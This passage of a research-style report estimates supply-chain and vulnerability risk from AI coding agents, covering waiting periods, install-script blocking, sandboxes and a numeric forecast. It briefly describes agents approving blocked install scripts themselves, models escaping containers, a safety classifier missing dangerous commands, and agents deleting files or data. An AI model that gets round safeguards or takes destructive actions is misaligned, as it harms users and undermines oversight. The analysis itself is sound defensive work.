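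For GitHub Actions, the tool replaced version labels with exact commit identifiers, which also protects a project if someone who controls a repository moves a label to different code. An attacker did this in 2025 with the popular component tj-actions/changed-files. A waiting period might not have stopped that attack, because the labels were old, but a project that specified a commit would have kept the original code.

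### The newest release that is old enough

YUL's rule conflicts with a waiting period. If an agent had pinned axios to 1.14.0 during the attack, a check that requires the latest release would have blocked the harmless version and recommended the malicious one. But a waiting period alone accepts any version that is old enough, no matter how many known vulnerabilities it has.

A combined rule could work like this:

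1. List the versions that are compatible with the project, and remove any that the registry has withdrawn.
2. Set aside those less than seven days old.
3. Choose the newest of the rest.
4. If it has a known vulnerability, and a reviewed public advisory names a younger release as the fix, choose exactly that release.
5. If no version qualifies, stop and ask the developer.

During the axios attack, step 2 would have set aside the malicious 1.14.1. Suppose that a month later, 1.14.0 is the newest version old enough to install. An advisory then reports a flaw in 1.14.0 and names 1.14.3, published the day before, as the fix. The agent could install 1.14.3 immediately but would still have to wait for 1.14.4.

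The exception should require an independent advisory, because an attacker with a maintainer's account can describe any release as an urgent fix. It should also cover only one version. Santos-Grueiro found 290 repositories that had exempted whole packages from pnpm's provenance rule, and a similar exemption for axios would have let in one of the attacker's releases.

Several tools already allow part of this exception. Dependabot proposes security updates immediately and overrides pnpm's and Yarn's own waiting periods. According to *Package managers need to cool down*, Elixir's package manager, Hex, lifts the wait automatically if the version in the lockfile has a published vulnerability. Cargo's experimental version requires the developer to request a recent release by its exact version number and records the choice in the lockfile.

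The exception only works once the advisory is public. In the npm data from Robinson and colleagues, the public record appeared an average of 19 days after the fix, so a seven-day wait would typically have ended by then. The exception matters most when maintainers publish the fix and the advisory together, which is also when attackers learn about the flaw.

### Blocking install scripts

npm 12 came out on 8 July 2026 with install scripts off by default, as Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, reports. pnpm had made the same change 18 months earlier. npm 12 also refuses dependencies that come directly from a Git repository or another web address unless the developer allows them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that a Git dependency could run code even for people who had already turned install scripts off.

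The developer can run `npm approve-scripts` to approve the scripts that a project needs, which saves the list in `package.json`. An agent can run the same command or edit the file, and may do so if a blocked script stops its task, so a harness should leave this approval to the developer.

Most known malicious packages run their attack during installation. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) describes a three-month search of new PyPI packages that found 233 malicious ones. The attack ran during installation in 94.4% of these and when a program imported the package in 4.2%. If attackers did not adapt, blocking all code during installation would stop the great majority of such attacks. But the search may have missed attacks that start later, and npm's new default does not protect Python users.

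Attackers can also easily get around a block on install scripts with malware that doesn't need one. The malware in chalk and debug redirected cryptocurrency payments from inside the web applications that loaded it. The malicious code in LiteLLM and Microsoft Agent Framework ran whenever Python started.

If malware can't act until the program runs, somebody has some time to find and remove it. Agents lose much of this time because they often install a package and run the project's tests a minute later. Blocking install scripts is still worthwhile, since worms such as ChainDrop have depended on them, but it will probably become less useful as attackers adapt.

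### What would a lockfile for commands look like?

A lockfile lets people repeat an installation that someone has already checked. The closest equivalent for commands is a script saved in the project, with a hash for every file it downloads. The developer reviews the script once, and the agent may run only that version. This would be a good replacement for instructions to download a script and run it immediately.

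However, the same command can have different effects on different machines. `rm -rf build` deletes a folder called `build`, and whether that is harmless depends on the current directory. Claude Code once deleted 48,000 files because a folder pointed to another location, which a record of the command's text would not have revealed. Other safeguards therefore limit what a command can do, regardless of its text.

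| Safeguard | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Which commands run without asking | A permitted program can start others |
| Sandbox | Which files and websites a command can reach | Ordinary work needs exceptions |
| Limited credentials | Which accounts and data it can use | Doesn't protect local files |
| Reversible actions | How long the damage lasts | Can't undo the theft of a secret |

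An allowlist works best for narrow commands that only read information. `npm test` is less safe because it runs whatever the manifest defines as the test, and the agent can edit the manifest. A classifier that checks each command is more flexible than a fixed list, but in Anthropic's own test, its classifier missed about one in nine dangerous commands.

A sandbox restricts what code can do even when nobody recognises the danger. Codex's default sandbox would probably have prevented the accidental deletion of files outside a project. A sandbox protects secrets less well if it allows access to the sites a developer normally uses. The malware in the Nx attack uploaded secrets to the victim's own GitHub account, so a sandbox that allowed connections to GitHub might not have stopped it. Models may also find ways out of a sandbox. *YUL* cites a study of how often the strongest models escape from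 containers, the isolated environments in which many agents run.

Limited credentials, such as a password that works only on a test database, would have made the largest difference in several of the database accidents. The best measurement of how much such limits help concerns publishing rights. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases, 20 of which attackers had published using only a stolen token. A registry setting that refuses such tokens would have stopped those 20 but none of the other 21, for which the attackers had taken over a maintainer's whole account.

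Being able to undo an agent's actions helps most with honest mistakes. Git can restore committed files, and one system cited in *YUL* saves a snapshot before the agent acts and restores it after a destructive command. A backup must be complete, recent and out of the agent's reach. In the Opus 5 accident, backups restored only part of the data. A backup also can't undo the theft of a password or recall an email the agent has sent to every member of the club.

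The tennis club could combine these safeguards cheaply. The agent would work in a container that holds the project and a test database of invented members. It would have no publishing token, and it could download packages but not connect to other sites. If it ran a wrong delete command, the developer could repair the damage in a few minutes. A malicious package could still reach the live booking page with the next release, because the container protects only the place where the agent works.

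## A forecast from the measured rates

In the central forecast, a team that accepts 1,000 agent changes a year adds about 24 vulnerabilities to its own code if people review the changes, and 40 if nobody does. The plausible range is 3 to 150. It is much harder to predict how many of these vulnerabilities attackers will exploit, because the available data cover published ones in widely used products.

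The forecast multiplies the four links between accepted code and harm:

incidents per year = *N* × *b* × (1 − *c*) × *e*

Here *N* is the number of changes, *b* the average number of flaws per change, *c* the share of flaws that the checks catch, and *e* the share of the remaining flaws that somebody exploits. An input is "measured" if a study counted it directly, "estimated" if it comes from measurements of something similar, and "assumed" if it is mostly a judgment.

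### How many vulnerabilities attackers exploit

The security company VulnCheck keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports 495 additions in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in the same period. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

This ratio is only a rough guide to the share of vulnerabilities that attackers ever exploit. 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year, and attackers may still exploit many of the newer vulnerabilities. The website Zero Day Clock publishes both counts but deliberately doesn't divide one by the other. One reason is that more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of CVEs even if attacks don't change.

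Catalogues also differ. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited from January to August 2026. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 new CVEs in those eight months, which would put the exploited share at 0.2%.

In the first half of 2026, exploitation grew much more slowly than disclosure. VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities gained 10% more entries than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVEs rose by 45%. That seems to have changed since. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that by 13 November VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs and 1,363 exploited vulnerabilities for the year. The exploited share was still about 1.4%, but 868 must have been added after June, at more than twice the earlier monthly rate. VulnCheck may have used slightly different rules for the two counts, but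 if they are comparable, exploitation is now growing about as fast as disclosure.

None of these figures describes flaws in one team's own code. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, find that attackers concentrate on a small group of high-impact CVEs. The tennis club's booking page is a single target, and no public advisory describes its flaws. The central case therefore assumes that attackers exploit 0.1% of such flaws, with 0.01% in the low case and the full 1.4% in the high case.

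### How soon they exploit them

Published times range from 80 days after disclosure to a week before a fix exists:

- VulnCheck's median for the first half of 2026 was 80 days from the publication of the CVE to the first evidence of exploitation, down from 120 days in 2025.
- The security company Rapid7 found an average of three days for serious vulnerabilities in the third quarter of 2026, and 71% of the exploitation it tracked began within a week (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).
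- Mandiant, Google's incident response company, estimates an average of minus seven days for 2025, according to Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*. Attackers often used a vulnerability before its fix came out.

These companies looked at different vulnerabilities. VulnCheck included old ones that attackers had only recently started to use, which lengthens the median. Rapid7 looked at 43 newly exploited vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Mandiant investigates break-ins, often at organisations that skilled attackers targeted.

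VulnCheck's data are the most useful for judging how much fast updates help. Attackers had exploited 116 of the 495 vulnerabilities by the day the CVE appeared, and another 75 within the following month. A team that installed every fix within 31 days of publication would have patched the other 304 (61%) before the first known attack, provided a fix was available. Teams have far less time once a working example of an attack is public. KIberblick cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that 88% of attacks with a public example began within 48 hours of its release.

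### How much code agents write

No reliable count of all agent-written code exists. The best available data are the GitHub pull requests that researchers can attribute to agents. In the sample that Singla and colleagues used, agents added or updated 37,574 dependencies in 33,596 pull requests, an average of 1.12 per pull request. The forecast uses this average and assumes that the team makes a round 1,000 changes a year.

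A team can replace the 1,000 with its own number. If agents let developers ship 25% more changes, as Anthropic reports for users of auto mode, every expected count below rises by 25% even if each change is as safe as before.

### One team, 1,000 changes

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New vulnerabilities per 100 changes | 1 | 4 | 15 | Estimated |
| Share that review catches | 70% | 40% | 10% | Assumed |
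| Share of the rest that attackers exploit | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.4% | Assumed; the high value is measured for published CVEs |
| Dependencies chosen per change | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | Measured |
| Share of these with a known vulnerability | 1.64% | 2.46% | 5% | Measured for people; measured for agents; assumed |
| Chance that one install is malicious | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Central estimated, others assumed |

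The three values in the first row come from very different evidence. Scanner findings changed in about 1.5% of the agents' uncommented Python pull requests, which suggests a low value near 1 per 100. The audited vibe-coded applications had 0.41 confirmed vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, or about 4 per 100 changes if each change has 100 lines. The high value is close to the 15.4% of agents' security-related pull requests in which a scanner found a new problem, although some of those findings may be false alarms.

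| Expected per year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vulnerabilities in the team's code, with review | 3 | 24 | 135 |
| The same, without review | 10 | 40 | 150 |
| Vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, with review | 0.0003 | 0.024 | 1.9 |
| The same, without review | 0.001 | 0.04 | 2.1 |
| Known-vulnerable versions, with review | 6 | 17 | 50 |
| The same, without review | 18 | 28 | 56 |
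| Chance of at least one malicious install | 0.1% | 1.1% | 11% |

The low case combines all the favourable values and the high case all the unfavourable ones, so the true rate is probably between them. The central case implies one exploited flaw per 42 years of changes with review and one per 25 years without, while the high case implies about two a year. A single team can learn little from such a wide range. For 10,000 similar teams, the central case gives 240 exploited flaws a year with review and 400 without.

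Dropping review multiplies the number of surviving flaws by 1/(1 − *c*). That factor is 3.3 in the low case, 1.7 in the central case and 1.1 in the high case, where review was already weak.

The number of flaws that review removes varies less, at 7, 16 and 15 a year. If each review takes 15 minutes, the team spends 250 hours a year, or about 16 hours per flaw removed in the central case. That may be worth the time for a payment system but not for a prototype. Review also finds ordinary bugs, which this calculation leaves out.

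Code review doesn't change the last row of the table, because a malicious package can run before anyone sees the change.

The forecast leaves out damaging commands because nobody knows how often agents run them, but we can calculate how rare they would have to be. If an agent runs 50 commands per change, the team's agents run 50,000 a year. The yearly chance of a disaster would then stay below 1% only if fewer than one command in five million caused one.

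### 10,000 dependency choices

At the rates that Singla and colleagues measured, agents would pick a known-vulnerable version 246 times in 10,000 choices and people 164 times, a difference of 82. If 1.4% of those versions had a flaw that attackers exploit somewhere, agents would pick about three exploited versions and people about two. An attack on this project might still fail.

A fixed version existed for 86.6% of the agents' vulnerable choices, so a tool that always picked the fixed version would cut the 246 vulnerable choices to 33, a fifth of the human number. The choice of tool could matter more than whether an agent or a person picks the version.

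The comparison reverses when measured per pull request. Agents chose 27.5 known-vulnerable versions per 1,000 pull requests and people chose 99.6, because each human pull request added or updated about six dependencies. People also fixed far more vulnerabilities, 298 per 1,000 to the agents' 25. The two groups may have had different tasks, so a team that hands this work to agents can't assume that either ratio will stay the same.

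### An invented package that carries malware

Averaged over the five models that Churilov tested, 2.7% of answers contained at least one invented package name. One of the 2,282 different names later became a package with known malware. If all names are equally common and the user installs every package in every answer, the chance that an answer leads to malware is:

0.027 × 1/2,282 ≈ 1 in 85,000

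If all 25 registered names had carried malware, the rate would be about 1 in 3,400. That is a generous upper limit for these data, because two of the packages contained no code.

Some invented names are much more common than others. The 104 names that all five models invented appeared an average of 26 times each, while the rest averaged fewer than two. The malicious package used one of the less common names. If that name was typical of its group, the risk was closer to 1 in 140,000. If the attacker had instead registered an average name from the 104, the risk would have been about 1 in 9,000, or roughly 15 times as high.

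The second assumption, that the package is always installed, makes the risk look too high. Developers don't run every answer, and an agent may check a name before installing the package. The calculation also assumes the malware was always available, but npm removed it. If it had been online for one of the six months, the risk would have been about 1 in 510,000.

Churilov estimates that a similar search for names to register would cost an attacker about $1,160 in model fees, and registration is free. The low rate so far may mean only that attackers have easier methods, such as stealing a maintainer's account.

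### A year of installs

If each install has a probability *p* of being malicious, the chance of at least one malicious install in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The central value of *p* comes from this estimate:

1. Over a full year, about one in 7,600 installs of LiteLLM would have been a malicious release. This is measured, but only for one compromised package.
2. From September 2025 to August 2026, the largest worm attacks compromised about 2,000 of npm's 3.5 million packages, or one in 1,750. Attackers prefer packages that people actually use, so the estimate assumes one in 1,000.
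3. An average npm install brought in 80 packages, according to a measurement from 2018.
4. Multiplying these gives 80 × 1/1,000 × 1/7,600, or about 1 in 95,000. The forecast rounds this to 1 in 100,000.

A "fresh" install fetches the newest version, so repeating an install from a lockfile doesn't count. The table uses the lower estimates of the share of malicious releases that waiting avoids, which are 76% for one day and 83% for seven days.

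| Fresh installs a year | No wait | One-day wait | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,120 (1,000 agent changes) | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 4,200 (one developer's machine) | 4.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 42,000 (ten such machines) | 34% | 9.6% | 6.9% |

The 4,200 comes from Bloom Security's estimate of about 350 package installs a month on a typical developer's machine. With a one-day wait, a developer could install four times as many packages at the same risk. Extending the wait from one day to seven adds much less protection.

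The formula assumes the installs are independent. Ten machines at one company often install the same package on the same day, so the 34% is probably too high. But if the company gets a malicious release, that release may reach several machines at once.

### If models share the same flaws

One objection to this forecast is that agents don't make independent mistakes, because thousands of teams use the same few models.

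This doesn't change the expected number of flaws, but it changes how much the number can vary. Suppose 10,000 teams ask a model for the same login feature, and each answer has a 4% chance of containing a certain flaw. On average, 400 teams get the flaw. If the mistakes are independent, the standard deviation is about 20, so the total will almost always be between 340 and 460. With a correlation ρ between any two answers, the variance is:

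*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ]

A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 197. If all the answers were identical, either every team would have the flaw or none would.

Different models also make some of the same mistakes. In LSCBench, the six agents each produced working, secure code for 16.4% to 25.1% of the tasks. If their results had been independent, at least one agent would have succeeded on about three quarters of the tasks, but at least one succeeded on only 44%. Some tasks are evidently hard for all six. A second model can still catch some flaws that the first misses, but fewer than its success rate would suggest.

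Invented package names overlap less. Churilov compared the models in pairs and found that each pair shared between 17% and 34% of its invented names. More than half of the 104 names that all five models invented differ by one character from a real package's name. A check for names that nearly match real ones would therefore catch many of the names most valuable to attackers.

Shared flaws can also raise the share of flaws that are exploited, because one attack then works against many targets. Private code would become more like a popular product in this respect, and the central estimate of 0.1% could rise towards 1.4%. At 1.4%, the central estimate of the number of exploited flaws would be 14 times higher, a much larger increase than dropping review would cause.

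### If attackers adapt

The measured rates describe what attackers did before defenders changed their habits. Suppose waiting periods become common and half of the attackers who would have been caught within a day write malware that stays hidden longer. A one-day wait would then block 38% of malicious releases. For 4,200 installs, the yearly risk would be 2.6%, compared with 1.0% if attackers didn't adapt. The wait would also give scanners more time to find the hidden code.

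Attackers were getting faster before 2026. Rapid7 (2026) reports that the number of newly disclosed serious vulnerabilities with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. Google's researchers suspect that attackers now use AI to compare a product before and after a fix, which shows where the vulnerability was. A security company's AI agent found a vulnerability in BeyondTrust, a remote access product, and a group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups were exploiting it by the end of the week.

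There is less evidence that AI has already transformed attacks. Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026 described AI as part of an operation, and a Rapid7 vice president said an AI-driven wave of exploitation "hasn't materialized". Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, so the true share could be higher. VulnCheck's totals also suggest that exploitation rose sharply after June, whatever the reason.

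Cheaper searches for flaws are probably the biggest threat to private code. An attacker won't spend a week looking for a flaw in a tennis club's site, but if an agent can do the search for a few dollars, small sites become worthwhile targets.

### If AI also finds and fixes flaws

The same tools can help defenders. Microsoft fixed a record 974 flaws in its monthly security update for September 2026, and CyberScoop attributes the growing totals to AI-assisted searching. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 CVEs of high or critical severity in June. That was roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before April, when Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview.

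More disclosed flaws don't mean that software has become less secure, because most of the flaws were already there and disclosure usually comes with a fix. The flaws that AI finds also don't seem unusually dangerous. VulnCheck examined 1,061 of them and found evidence of exploitation for 14 (1.3%), about the same share as for all vulnerabilities.

Fixing flaws faster can matter as much as writing code more carefully. In a steady state, the average number of open flaws equals the number added per year multiplied by the average number of years each one stays open. A team that adds 24 flaws a year and leaves each open for five years has about 120 open at any time. In the npm data from Robinson and colleagues, the average time between the first vulnerable version and the fix is roughly five years.

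| | Flaws added per year | Average time until fixed | Open flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, slow repair | 24 | 5 years | 120 |
| No review, slow repair | 40 | 5 years | 200 |
| No review, faster repair | 40 | 2 years | 80 |
| Review, fast repair | 24 | 1 year | 24 |

A team that stopped reviewing changes but used agents to find and fix flaws within two years would end up with fewer open flaws than a team that reviewed every change but rarely rechecked old code. Fixing flaws later would not help against malicious packages, which do their damage immediately.

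Most projects probably won't get fast repairs. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with AI. By 9 November, VulnCheck had matched 442 published CVEs to Anthropic, less than 2% of that number. Developers can fix a flaw without publishing a CVE, so the share of findings they fixed may be higher. But people still have to check the reports and test the fixes. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that an Anthropic model had found.

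A tennis club has no such budget. The developers of curl now handle reports of minor vulnerabilities in public, partly so that more people can help. Small projects without active maintainers may get many reports but few repairs, as happened with the copied file server. Over the next year, AI-assisted repair will probably reduce risk much more in large products than in small applications.

### How earlier forecasts did

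The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) forecasts the number of new CVEs each year. In February 2026, its median forecast for the year was 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). By the end of April, disclosures were 46.3% above the expected level (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000 in June. In late September, The Record reported that experts expected 96,000.

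By 13 November the total had passed 100,000, which is 69% above the February median. If disclosures continue at August's rate of 10,740 a month, the total will reach about 117,000 by the end of the year, just inside FIRST's interval. The rate since August appears to have been higher, so the total may well exceed the upper limit.

FIRST's median was inaccurate, but its wide interval showed that a result like this was possible. The forecast missed mainly because AI tools became much better at finding flaws, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). A forecast based on past rates could not include that change.

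The same could happen to the forecast for agents. Most of its rates come from models that companies have since replaced, and a new model or a new default setting in a popular harness could change those rates within weeks. The CVE total is a bad test of this forecast because it depends strongly on how hard people look for flaws.

### What would prove this forecast wrong

These predictions are for 2027, and researchers could check each of them with methods they have already used.

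| Prediction for 2027 | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Agents choose a known-vulnerable version for 1% to 5% of dependencies | A large study of current agents finds a rate outside this range |
| 1,000 merged agent changes contain between 3 and 150 new vulnerabilities | Experts audit a random sample and find a rate outside this range |
| Projects that drop review have 1.1 to 3.3 times as many new flaws | A comparison of similar projects doing similar tasks finds a ratio outside this range |
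| At most 1% of invented package names carry malware within six months | A repeat of Churilov's registry check finds more |
| Attackers compromise genuine packages at least once a month | A full quarter passes without a documented case |
| VulnCheck's ratio of exploited vulnerabilities to new CVEs stays between 1% and 3% | The ratio for the full year is outside this range |

Some of these results would be good news. For example, the rate of known-vulnerable versions could fall well below 1% if most harnesses began to check versions automatically.

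The most valuable test would measure the weakest input, the share of private flaws that attackers exploit. A company that hosts many agent-built applications could audit a random sample of them, fix the most dangerous flaws immediately, and search its past access logs for attacks on any of the flaws it found. In the central case, attackers would have exploited about ten of 10,000 flaws. If they had exploited more than 140, even the high case would be too low.
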